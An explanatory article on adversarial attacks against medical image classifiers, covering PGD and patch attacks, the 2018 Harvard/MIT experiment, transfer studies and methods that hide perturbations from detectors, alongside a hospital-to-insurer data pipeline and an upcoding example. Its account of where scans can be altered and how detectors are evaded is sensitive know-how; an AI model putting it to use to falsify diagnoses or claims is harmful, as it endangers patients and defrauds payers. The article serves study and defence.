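# Adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI and the debate over clinical AI regulation

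## What is an adversarial attack on a medical image?

An adversarial attack on a medical image is a deliberate change to an X-ray, eye photograph or other medical image that makes a computer program misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to see. Computer scientists studied such attacks on ordinary photographs for several years, mostly without considering medicine. In April 2018, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues at Harvard and MIT used them to reverse the output of three medical image models. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, they also argued that the US health care payment system gives people a financial incentive to carry out such attacks. Their warning became part of the debate over how governments should regulate AI in medicine.

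### How a diagnostic classifier reaches a decision

The target of the attack is an image classifier. Its input is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel in a colour picture). The program combines these numbers with a large set of weights, which its developers fixed beforehand by training it on images with known diagnoses. The output is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of disease. The simplest classifier of this kind, logistic regression, fits on one line:

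*p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of pixel values, *w* is the list of weights, and *w*·*x* is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. The constant *b* is added to that sum, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Most modern medical image software uses deep neural networks, which apply many layers of similar arithmetic.

A clinic needs a yes or a no, so the developers also set a threshold. If it is 0.5, a patient who scores 0.52 gets a referral and one who scores 0.48 does not. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the system flags) and reduces specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears). To judge a model apart from any one threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.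 An AUROC of 0 means that every healthy case scores above every diseased one. This hardly ever happens by accident, but a thorough attacker would aim for it.

### From spam to photographs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, stress that an adversary must have supplied the image, but the image itself need not be special. A blurry X-ray that a model gets wrong is an adversarial example only if someone added the blur to cause the error. The added change is called a perturbation. The best-known perturbations are invisible, but the definition doesn't require them to be.

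Spammers were using adversarial attacks before anyone tried them on medical images. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described how spammers added innocent words to their emails and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. The paper models this as a game between spammer and filter. The filter adds up the evidence from each word and blocks any message whose total exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the total back under the threshold while preserving the sales pitch, and gives up if they cost more than a delivered message is worth. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field from this work and object to colleagues who date it from neural network research a decade later. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early attacks of this type even further back, to a theoretical study from 1988.

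Neural networks made adversarial attacks famous. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network classified correctly and used a computer to search for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choosing. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, and in one set of pictures the network labelled everything an ostrich. Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but 0% of the time under a much smaller designed perturbation. An image built against one network also often fooled another, which is called transfer. The success rate varied widely, with transferred examples producing error rates from 2% to 87% between different digit classifiers.

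Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which the one-line classifier above can illustrate with some invented numbers. Suppose a greyscale image has a million pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.001. The attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.004, about one of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, and darkens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the sum by only 0.000004 on average, but a million of them raise it by 4, which is enough to move the probability of disease from 12% to 88%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the sum by about 0.004.

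Deep networks are not linear in this simple way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close enough. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts all the pixels at once by one small step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which the Harvard and MIT group used, takes many such steps while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the original. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a defence called adversarial training, in which developers include adversarial examples in the training data. It cut one network's error rate on attacked images of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. NIST still counts adversarial training among the most promising defences, but it tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

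### One scan, from the device to the claim

A hospital image goes through many steps. The first four below follow *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024), which describes a working system that checks abdominal CT scans for fatty liver. The last two follow the account of medical billing by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues in *Science* (2019).

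1. A technologist scans the patient, and the scanner saves the images in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. A DICOM file holds the pixels together with the patient's details and the scanner settings. The technologist controls positioning and exposure, and so can influence the picture before any file exists.
2. The scanner sends the file to the PACS, the hospital archive that stores and distributes images. Staff with the right permissions could replace a file there, and sometimes outsiders could too. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, cite several surveys that each found hundreds of these archives exposed to the internet.
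3. The PACS forwards a copy to the AI software, in this case on a cloud server. The software outlines the liver and spleen and measures their density. A liver reading below 40 on the CT density scale, or more than 10 below the spleen's, counts as fatty liver. Whoever administers the server could alter this copy while the original in the archive stayed intact.
4. A radiologist checks the coloured outlines that the software drew and inserts the measurements into the written report. The radiologist could change the finding without touching a pixel.
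5. Billing staff turn the report into codes and send a claim to the insurer. They choose the codes. If the insurer wants to see the scan, the hospital or clinic also chooses which file to send.
6. The insurer's software checks the claim. From here the insurer's own staff and contractors hold the data, and their employer gains when a claim fails.

Most of these people are authorized to handle the file, so passwords and firewalls offer limited protection. Cryptographic signatures, which the DICOM standard has included since 2001, offer more because they expose any later change to the file, but Eichelberg and colleagues note that most imaging devices don't support them. The *Science* article proposes a similar measure, which is to compute and store a short "fingerprint" of the image at the moment of capture, then compare it with the fingerprint of whatever image later reaches the AI. Neither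 measure would detect manipulation that happens before capture, such as a technologist tilting the camera.

### Providers, payers and codes

In the US system, the provider is the doctor or hospital that delivers care, and the payer is the private insurer or public programme that pays for it. Under the common fee-for-service arrangement, the provider is paid separately for each service. A claim describes the visit using procedure codes, which record what the provider did, and diagnosis codes, which record what was wrong with the patient. The diagnosis codes are so detailed that Finlayson and colleagues found one for a follow-up visit after being sucked into a jet engine. The payer's software, which increasingly relies on machine learning, then checks for combinations of codes that seem unjustified. For some treatments, the payer also requires prior authorisation, which means the provider must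 get approval before treating the patient.

Upcoding is billing for a more expensive service or diagnosis than the one that applies. In a hypothetical case, a clinic performs a CT scan of a patient's abdomen without contrast dye and finds a fatty liver. It submits the procedure code for that scan, 74150, with the diagnosis code for fatty liver. The payer's software confirms that the patient has cover and that the scan suits the diagnosis, and the payer sends $200. If the clinic had instead entered 74176, which covers the abdomen and pelvis, the payer would have sent $320, even though the pelvis was never scanned.

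That didn't require altering an image, and no diagnostic AI was involved. An adversarial example becomes useful only if the payer asks for the scan itself and uses a classifier to check whether it supports the claim. In 2018 such checks were still only a prediction, but Finlayson and colleagues thought it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would adopt them.

### Poisoned data, forged scans and ransomware

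Several other attacks on medical images have little in common with adversarial examples beyond the target. An adversarial example changes only the input and leaves the model unchanged. Data poisoning happens earlier, while developers are still training the model. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made a spam filter useless by controlling 1% of the messages it learned from.

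A forged scan has been visibly altered to add or remove a disease, so it can deceive people as well as software. *Information Hiding in the DICOM Message Service and Upper Layer Service* (2022) describes a demonstration in which researchers erased signs of illness from three-dimensional scans and misled both radiologists and AI screening tools. With an invisible perturbation, by contrast, the radiologist still sees an accurate picture.

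Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. It accounted for half of all cybersecurity incidents in hospitals in 2017, according to figures that Eichelberg and colleagues cite. It blocks access to images instead of falsifying them, and the criminals need the hospital to notice the attack to get paid.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

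Whether these attacks are dangerous in practice depends on the attacker. Security researchers set out their assumptions in a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change.

The attacker's knowledge of the model gets the most attention. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal weights, and can calculate the most damaging perturbation directly. Dalvi and colleagues assumed their spammer had this knowledge. A year later, *Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, called that assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such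 queries. An attacker who can't query the model at all may train a substitute, attack that, and rely on the same attack working on the original. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. White-box tests remain useful to defenders because they show the worst case.

Gilmer and colleagues also ask where the original image came from, whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and which changes the attacker is free to make. Those changes may range from a perturbation that nobody could detect even beside the original to any input at all. An attacker who doesn't need stealth could use an adversarial patch, a visible image fragment that changes a model's output on almost any picture it is placed in.

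Medical attackers differ in their goals and constraints. A clinic trying to get a claim past an insurer's AI wants the classifier to mistake a healthy image for a diseased one. The clinic can choose which patient's image to alter, and the altered image only has to look genuine to an auditor who has never seen the original. But the clinic probably knows little about the model and may get only one result per claim. An intruder in a hospital archive who wants to harm a particular patient has to alter that patient's scan, which a radiologist will probably also examine.

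### The device of April 2018

That last safeguard, a doctor looking at the image, had just become optional. On 11 April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018) reported that it was the first device the FDA had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff photograph the patient's retinas and upload the pictures to a cloud server. Within minutes, the software either recommends a referral to an eye specialist or reports a negative result. Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) explains that a primary care practice with no eye specialist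 can use the system because no clinician has to interpret the image.

The evidence for the decision came from a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) reports that the system reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, both above the targets the investigators had set in advance. The trial measured how often the system erred on unaltered photographs of clinic patients, so it doesn't indicate how the system would perform on images designed to defeat it.

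Finlayson and colleagues released their paper four days after the FDA's announcement and cited it in their opening paragraph. They took it as legal approval, in at least one setting, for removing the doctor from the decision. That is fair, but the setting is narrow because "autonomous" here means that the software screens people for referral and does not make a final diagnosis, as *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) points out. A specialist examining the patient would therefore probably catch a false alarm, but a patient given a false all-clear would go home without any doctor having looked at the photograph.

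## What did the first demonstration on medical classifiers show?

Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers that they had trained themselves on public images, rather than IDx-DR or any other product. One classified eye photographs, one chest X-rays and one close-up pictures of moles. With full access to a model, they got it to misclassify every image in the test set. With access only to a substitute model, they got between 62% (for moles) and almost 100% (for eyes) of the images misclassified. They believed that nobody had carried out an adversarial attack on a medical system before. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) mentions just one other early study, which Paschali and colleagues published in the same year as Finlayson's.

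### Three models trained on public images

The eye model detected diabetic retinopathy, the disease that IDx-DR screens for. Its photographs came from a competition on the data science site Kaggle to grade the disease's severity. Finlayson and colleagues needed only a yes-or-no label, so they counted grade 2 or worse as "referable", meaning the patient should see a specialist. They pooled the competition's training and test images and re-split them, with about 88% of patients for training and 12% for testing.

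The X-ray model looked for pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked into the space around a lung and can make the lung collapse. The images came from a public collection called ChestX-Ray14. Those with the label "pneumothorax" served as cases and those with the label "no finding" as controls. Some patients had X-rays of both kinds, and the researchers left those patients out of the control group. The skin model had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, using pictures from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. For both of these tasks, about 85% of the data went into training and 15% into testing. (The notes to the released code, in a repository called *adversarial medicine*, give a rougher figure of 80/20 for all three.)

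The researchers split the data by patient so that nobody's images would appear in both the training and test sets. Finlayson and colleagues point out that X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. A model trained on a patient's images might therefore recognise the patient instead of the disease during testing, which would inflate its score.

All three models were copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers. Finlayson and colleagues started with a version that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on medical images. The best-known medical classifiers of the time were built in much the same way. The team did little to tune the models, but they were still fairly accurate on unaltered images, from 87.6% for moles to 94.9% for X-rays. Accuracy can be misleading when most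 of the test images are healthy, because a model that always answered "healthy" would also score well. But such a model would have an AUROC of 0.5, and these three had AUROCs between 0.858 and 0.937.

### How projected gradient descent alters an image

Training adjusts a model's weights to make its errors smaller. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the error larger. It measures the error with the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct diagnosis. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version that the medical experiment followed. One step looks like this:

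*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ *L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)) )

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, θ stands for the model's weights, *y* is the correct diagnosis and *L* is the loss. The symbol ∇ₓ denotes the gradient, a list that gives, for each value in the image, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. The step size is α. The Π stands for projection, which keeps every value within a fixed distance ε of where it started. In practice, the attacker's computer does the following:

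1. It runs the current image through the model and calculates the loss.
2. It works backwards through the network to get the gradient. A single backward pass covers every pixel, so this is cheap.
3. It raises each value that has a positive gradient by α and lowers each value that has a negative gradient by α. The size of the gradient doesn't matter, only its sign.
4. It pulls back any value that is now more than ε from the original. It also has to keep brightness within the range that an image can hold, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls value-clipping.
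5. It starts again from the new image. Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 rounds with ε set to 0.02.

If a pixel starts at 0.300 and α is 0.005, four rounds with a positive gradient raise it to 0.320. A fifth would raise it to 0.325, but the projection returns it to 0.320. If changes elsewhere in the image then make the pixel's gradient negative, the next round lowers it to 0.315. The pixel can change direction any number of times, but it always stays between 0.280 and 0.320.

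The formula in the medical paper uses ε for both the step size and the limit. Taken literally, this would move every pixel by the full 0.02 in the first round, and afterwards the pixel could only jump between its original value and the two extremes. This is probably just loose notation, since the team ran the attack with CleverHans, a software library whose documentation for the *attacks module* lists the maximum distortion and the step size as separate settings. The paper states only the limit, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment exactly has to look for the step size in the code.

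The fast gradient sign method is weaker than PGD because it takes only one step. The gradient describes how the model responds close to the current image, and a deep network may respond differently a little further away. PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step.

Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD depends on a lucky starting point. For each of several images, they ran it from 100,000 random points within the allowed range. The resulting images were roughly as far apart as random points would be, but they raised the loss by similar amounts. The team conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested handwritten digits and small everyday photographs, not medical images, but their results suggest that a typical image has a great many harmful perturbations and that an attacker with access to the gradients can find one without a lucky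 starting point.

### What a limit of 0.02 means

The paper doesn't state the scale on which 0.02 is measured, but the released code suggests what it is. The script *craft_attack_patch.py* stores brightness on a scale from −1 to 1 and converts it to ordinary grey levels, which run from 0 to 255, by adding 1 and multiplying by 127.5. On that scale, a change of 0.02 is 2.55 grey levels, or 1% of the full range, so a pixel with a brightness of 128 could end up anywhere between about 125 and 131. The script belongs to the patch attack and not to PGD, but both attacks load the same model file, so the scale should be the same. For comparison, the best-known example by Goodfellow and colleagues changed each value in a photograph by about one grey level.

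The combined effect of such small changes depends on the number of inputs. The models took images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. Suppose for a moment that the classifier is linear, like logistic regression, and that each weight has a size of 0.01. (That weight is invented, but the other numbers come from the experiment.) If the attacker moves every input by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score, the changes add up to

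150,528 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 30.

If the attacker instead picks each direction by tossing a coin, the total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, and the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.08.

Both images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but one shifts the classifier's score almost 400 times as much as the other. A shift of 30 can take the score from −15 to 15, which raises the probability of disease from about 3 in 10 million to nearly 100%. A shift of 0.08 raises a probability of 50% to 52%.

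This reasoning is exact for a truly linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of only 1.6%. A single-step attack raised the error rate to 99%. The images had only 784 pixels, and the researchers changed each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, which is plainly visible. A medical image has many more pixels for an attacker to change.

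ResNet-50 isn't linear, though, and researchers dispute how well the argument applies to it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. A network of this general type is linear within small regions and changes its behaviour at the borders between them. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They didn't, and the path from one to the other crossed more borders than a path in a random direction. So the arithmetic can't predict what a particular deep network will do, or replace a test with random noise of the same size, which the medical experiment didn't include. The evidence that random noise is much less harmful comes from other images, such as the digits that Szegedy and colleagues used.

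### Adversarial patches

With PGD, the attacker must compute a new perturbation for every image. A later version of the paper added a method that avoids this, borrowed from *Adversarial Patch* (2017). In that work, researchers designed a round sticker that made a classifier identify a toaster. When they photographed the sticker on a table, the classifier labeled the picture "toaster" with 99% confidence. They didn't need to know in advance what else would be in the picture.

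To get this effect, the attacker looks for the patch *p* that solves

maximise over *p*: E[ log *P*( *ŷ* | *A*(*p*, *X*, *L*, *T*) ) ].

The function *A* rotates and resizes the patch (*T*), then pastes it onto an image *X* at location *L*. *P* is the probability the model gives to *ŷ*, the answer the attacker wants. E is an average over many images, locations and rotations. A patch that scores well on this average can't depend on the details of any one image, so it also works on images the attacker has never seen.

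The released script for the mole pictures starts with a blank patch and pastes it onto eight training images at a time in random places, tilting it by up to 22.5 degrees and varying its size. It then adjusts the patch's pixels so that the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability. The model stays the same. One patch targets "melanoma" and another targets "benign", and the script tries each only on images of the opposite kind.

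The patch used in the tests was easy to see, at 40% of the image's width and about an eighth of its area. PGD changes every pixel by a tiny amount, while a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount and leaves the rest of the image unaltered.

Finlayson and colleagues made control patches out of real medical images, because a large sticker on a photograph of a mole might change the diagnosis just by hiding the mole, and a sticker showing part of a melanoma might change it for a sensible reason. They chose the images that the model classified most confidently as the desired diagnosis, shrank them to the size of the adversarial patch and pasted them on with the same random rotations. An adversarial patch's success is evidence of a hidden weakness in the model only if the patch does better than this control.

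### The results

The researchers ran each attack in a white-box and a black-box version. For the white-box version, they calculated the perturbation or patch on the target model itself. For the black-box version, they trained a second ResNet-50 separately, built the attack against it, and then gave the altered images to the target. This table shows their results for PGD. "Average confidence" is the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, right or wrong.

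| Task | Images | Accuracy | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | Unaltered | 91.0% | 0.910 | 90.4% |
| | White-box PGD | 0.00% | 0.000 | 100.0% |
| | Black-box PGD | 0.01% | 0.002 | 90.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Unaltered | 94.9% | 0.937 | 96.1% |
| | White-box PGD | 0.00% | 0.000 | 100.0% |
| | Black-box PGD | 15.1% | 0.014 | 92.6% |
| Melanoma | Unaltered | 87.6% | 0.858 | 94.1% |
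| | White-box PGD | 0.00% | 0.000 | 100.0% |
| | Black-box PGD | 37.9% | 0.071 | 92.0% |

In the white-box attack, the models got every image wrong, and they were more confident in these wrong answers than in their answers on the original images. A clinic that used low confidence as a warning sign, for example by sending uncertain cases to a specialist, would therefore have caught none of the errors.

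The black-box results vary much more. The attack transferred almost perfectly to the eye model, which got only about one image in 10,000 right. The skin model still got 37.9% of the mole images right, down from 87.6% on the originals, so the attack spoiled a little more than half of its correct answers. Finlayson and colleagues describe all of their adversarial attacks, including the patches, as extremely successful, which is too strong for the black-box PGD attack on the mole images.

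AUROC varied less across the attacks, falling close to 0 in every case, which is worse than guessing. If 10 of a clinic's 100 patients had the disease, tossing a coin would refer about 5 of those 10 to a specialist, but a clinic relying on a model under white-box attack would refer none of them and all 90 healthy patients instead.

The AUROC can be close to 0 even when the model gets many images right. Suppose the threshold for "melanoma" is 0.5. After an attack, two harmless moles score 0.30 and 0.40, while two melanomas score 0.05 and 0.10. The model labels all four harmless, so its accuracy is 50%. But both melanomas score below both harmless moles, so the AUROC is 0. The clinic can't fix this by lowering the threshold, because any threshold low enough to catch a melanoma would also flag every harmless mole. Something similar probably happened to the skin model, which had an accuracy of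 37.9% and an AUROC of 0.071.

A model with an AUROC of 0 would be perfect if one reversed its answers, because the attack uses the correct diagnosis. PGD pushes each image away from the true answer *y*, so sick patients' images move towards "healthy" and healthy patients' images towards "sick". Reversing the answers would only work if the clinic knew which images an attacker had altered, and in the experiment all of them were. A real attacker would more likely alter a few images in one direction only, for example to make an insurer's software confirm a disease that the patient doesn't have. If an attacker altered 5 images out of 1,000, the model's overall accuracy would drop by half a percentage point at most, and a routine performance check would probably miss it.

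### Home-made models and a familiar design

The experiment shows that a typical medical classifier of 2018 had the same weakness as classifiers of everyday photographs, but not that anyone could have fooled a product that was on sale. In the notes to the code, the author reports "big problems in these datasets" and asks people not to trust the models as anything more than proofs of concept. Bad labels would mostly cast doubt on the models' accuracy on unaltered images. They matter less for the attack, because it demonstrates that the model changes its answer when the altered picture looks the same as the original.

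A PGD attacker also needs access to the digital file after the scanner saves it and before the AI reads it. A technologist could not shift 150,528 brightness values by two or three grey levels each by adjusting a lamp or moving the patient. The experiment may have made the attack easier than it would be in a hospital, because the patch script works on images already shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and PGD presumably did too. An intruder in a hospital archive would find the full-size original, and the perturbation would have to still work after whatever resizing the AI software does.

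In theory, someone could use a patch without access to the image file by sticking it on the skin next to a mole before taking the photograph. But the released code adds its patches digitally, so it doesn't test whether a printed patch would still work when photographed. Finlayson and colleagues argue that physical attacks are easier in medicine than in traffic, because hospitals take images in standard positions with standard exposure, while a self-driving car's cameras record a road sign from many angles and in changing light.

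The black-box attacker had some knowledge of the target. The substitute had the same design, and the two models presumably learned from the same images, since the paper describes only one training set per task. In the first version of the paper, the researchers called this kind of black-box attack slightly "gray". They defended it by arguing that most successful medical classifiers were adaptations of a few standard networks, and that developers would have to publish their designs to win approval. According to the notes to the code, results with Inception, another standard network, were nearly identical, which makes it unlikely that ResNet-50 was unusually vulnerable. Those results don't show whether an attack built on one design would fool the other, a question later experiments examined. An attacker who guessed the design correctly would still need suitable training images, which a company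 can keep private even if it publishes everything else.

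## Do the attacks still work when the attacker knows less or the model is newer?

An attacker who has to use a substitute model usually does much worse when the substitute differs from the target. The 2018 experiment couldn't show this because its substitute closely resembled the target. Newer models are still vulnerable. In 2026, researchers badly degraded the performance of seven large pathology models with a single noise pattern. Many newer systems also read text alongside images, and an attacker can mislead them by writing a sentence into the image.

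### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues rebuilt Finlayson's three classifiers from the same image collections. With full access to each model, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would defeat it almost every time. PGD and two similar methods succeeded with the change to each pixel limited to less than 1/255, or roughly one grey level. At 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to zero on the eye and X-ray models and to 0.43% on the mole model. The researchers cite a limit of more than 8/255 for everyday photographs.

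That comparison uses two different definitions of success. The figure for photographs comes from another group's work on targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the model should give. Ma and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, which is usually easier to achieve when there are many labels. In their X-ray tests, accuracy under a weak single-step attack fell as the number of possible diagnoses rose, from 16.3% with two to 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four, although the models with more diagnoses were also less accurate to begin with. A photograph classifier with a thousand labels would therefore probably fail well below 8/255 if any wrong answer counted.

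The X-ray model also seems to have been poor. It classified 94% of unaltered images correctly, but its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.937 for Finlayson's version, so it may have been labeling almost every image "healthy".

Ma and colleagues offer two reasons why medical models might still be more fragile. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, and the model's output is sensitive to large areas of it that have nothing to do with the disease. The researchers admit that this is only a partial explanation, since many photographs have complex textures too. They put more weight on the second reason, the size of the networks. ResNet-50 was built to distinguish a thousand kinds of object, a much harder task than detecting one disease. An oversized network can have a loss that changes abruptly around each image. When the researchers moved away from a medical image in adversarial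 directions, the loss rose sharply, while around photographs it stayed fairly flat. Their argument would be stronger if they had also run the same attack on a smaller network.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, from May 2026, still describes medical images as unusually fragile, but gives a different explanation: they are highly standardised, and their foregrounds and backgrounds look alike.

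### Easy to detect, until the attacker adapts

Ma and colleagues also tried to detect the altered images and found it surprisingly easy. Their detectors use the network's features, the numbers its inner layers compute on the way to a decision, instead of the pixels. One detector measures how closely an image's features resemble those of training images with the same diagnosis, because an adversarial image's features tend to be far from all of them. It had an AUROC above 0.99 against all four attacks on all three tasks, meaning it almost always rated an altered image as more suspicious than a clean one. On photographs, detectors of this kind often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. Another detector, trained on images from only one attack method, also caught images altered by the other methods.

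The researchers think altered medical images stand out because clean ones have such simple features. In a photograph of a cat, a perturbation might shift the network's attention from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In a medical image, the attention moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, found a more exact reason. Suppose a model has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the attacker wants answer 1. The attacker's loss *J* then changes with each feature *z*ᵢ in the second-last layer as follows:

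∂*J*/∂*z*ᵢ = (1 − *p*₁)(*w*ᵢ₀ − *w*ᵢ₁)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model currently assigns to answer 1, and *w*ᵢ₀ and *w*ᵢ₁ are the weights that connect the feature to the two answers. The weights are fixed and 1 − *p*₁ is always positive, so the sign of the result never changes. Each step of the attack therefore pushes a given feature in the same direction, and after enough steps the feature may reach a value that no real image produces.

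This also holds for everyday photographs, but attacks can change a network's internal features more on medical images. Yao and colleagues altered images by at most about one grey level to raise the average output of one late layer in ResNet-50. The average rose from 0.375 to 2.048 for eye photographs, but only from about 0.19 to 0.26 for small everyday photographs.

An attacker who can easily shift a model's features can also make them look normal. Yao and colleagues added a second goal to the attack: keeping the features at every layer close to those of clean images with the desired diagnosis. When they added this goal to PGD on eye photographs, the AUROC of the detector based on resemblance to training images fell from 0.994 to 0.734. The AUROC of a detector that used a different measure of distance fell from 1.00 to 0.042, meaning it usually rated the altered images as more normal than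 the real ones. On X-rays, that detector's AUROC fell to 0. The same set of altered images got past all the detectors, so the attackers didn't have to tailor the attack to any one of them.

Hiding an attack makes it less likely to succeed when the attacker knows less about the target. When Yao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew only the target's design, they had to allow perturbations four times as large. Against ResNet-50, the ordinary attack then succeeded on 83.2% of images and the hidden version on 68.2%. Yao, He and colleagues (2023) later extended the method to three-dimensional scans in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* and found these even more vulnerable than flat images.

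Detectors like these could still catch someone who downloads a standard attack and runs it unchanged, but they offer little protection against an attacker who expects a detector.

### What makes an attack transfer

The most informative study of black-box attacks on medical images is *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, by Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020). They noted that earlier black-box studies in medicine had all trained the target model and the attacker's substitute model on the same data. To see how much this mattered, they varied the substitute's training images, design and starting weights. Their attacker couldn't query the target.

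They used eye photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, and two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Some networks began with weights from ImageNet (called pretraining), as Finlayson's did, and the others began with random weights. The team split the medical images in half by patient so that a substitute could learn from different people than the target did. The perturbation limit was 0.02 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, apparently the same as Finlayson's.

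The table gives the target's average AUROC under the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Starting weights (both models) | Substitute's design | Substitute's training images | Eye | X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | Same | Same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | Different | Same | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
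| Random | No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Same | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | Same | Other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Random | Same | Other patients, half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Random | Different | Same | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | Different | Other patients, half as many | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The second row recreates Finlayson's conditions and, for eye photographs, the result. The last row is closer to what an outsider would face when attacking a company's private model. There the attack lowers the AUROC for eye photographs only from 0.86 to 0.80.

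Pretraining helped attacks transfer most on eye photographs. Two pretrained models probably retain much of what they learned from ImageNet, so they make similar mistakes. Consistent with this, pretraining also improved accuracy most on eye photographs. On the lymph node images it didn't improve accuracy, and attacks transferred worse between pretrained models than between randomly initialized ones. Knowing that the target is pretrained helps an attacker. When the target was pretrained and the substitute wasn't, the eye model kept an AUROC of 0.80 under attack, even though both models had the same design and training images.

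Small private datasets didn't protect pretrained models. Researchers trained target models on about 3,900 eye photographs and attacked them using substitute models trained on ten times as many photographs of other patients. With pretraining and a shared design, the target's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. Without pretraining, it fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but that model was only slightly better than chance (0.5) before the attack.

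Bortsova and colleagues also ran the control that the 2018 experiment lacked. They shuffled each perturbation, so that the pixels changed by the same amounts but in different places. At a limit of 0.02, PGD cut the eye model's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.56, while the shuffled noise cut it only to 0.85, so the damage came from the arrangement of the changes.

A larger perturbation transfers better but is easier to see. PGD reduced the eye model's AUROC to 0.72 at a limit of 0.01 and to 0.34 at 0.06. When the researchers compared altered and original X-rays side by side, they could see subtle changes at 0.02. They judged this themselves and recommended a blinded study with medical experts. An attacker with full access needs to change the image by only about one grey level, which nobody would notice, but an attacker without access needs a larger change that may leave visible traces. Bortsova and colleagues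 therefore disagreed with Ma's group about how easy medical systems are to attack, at least for black-box attackers.

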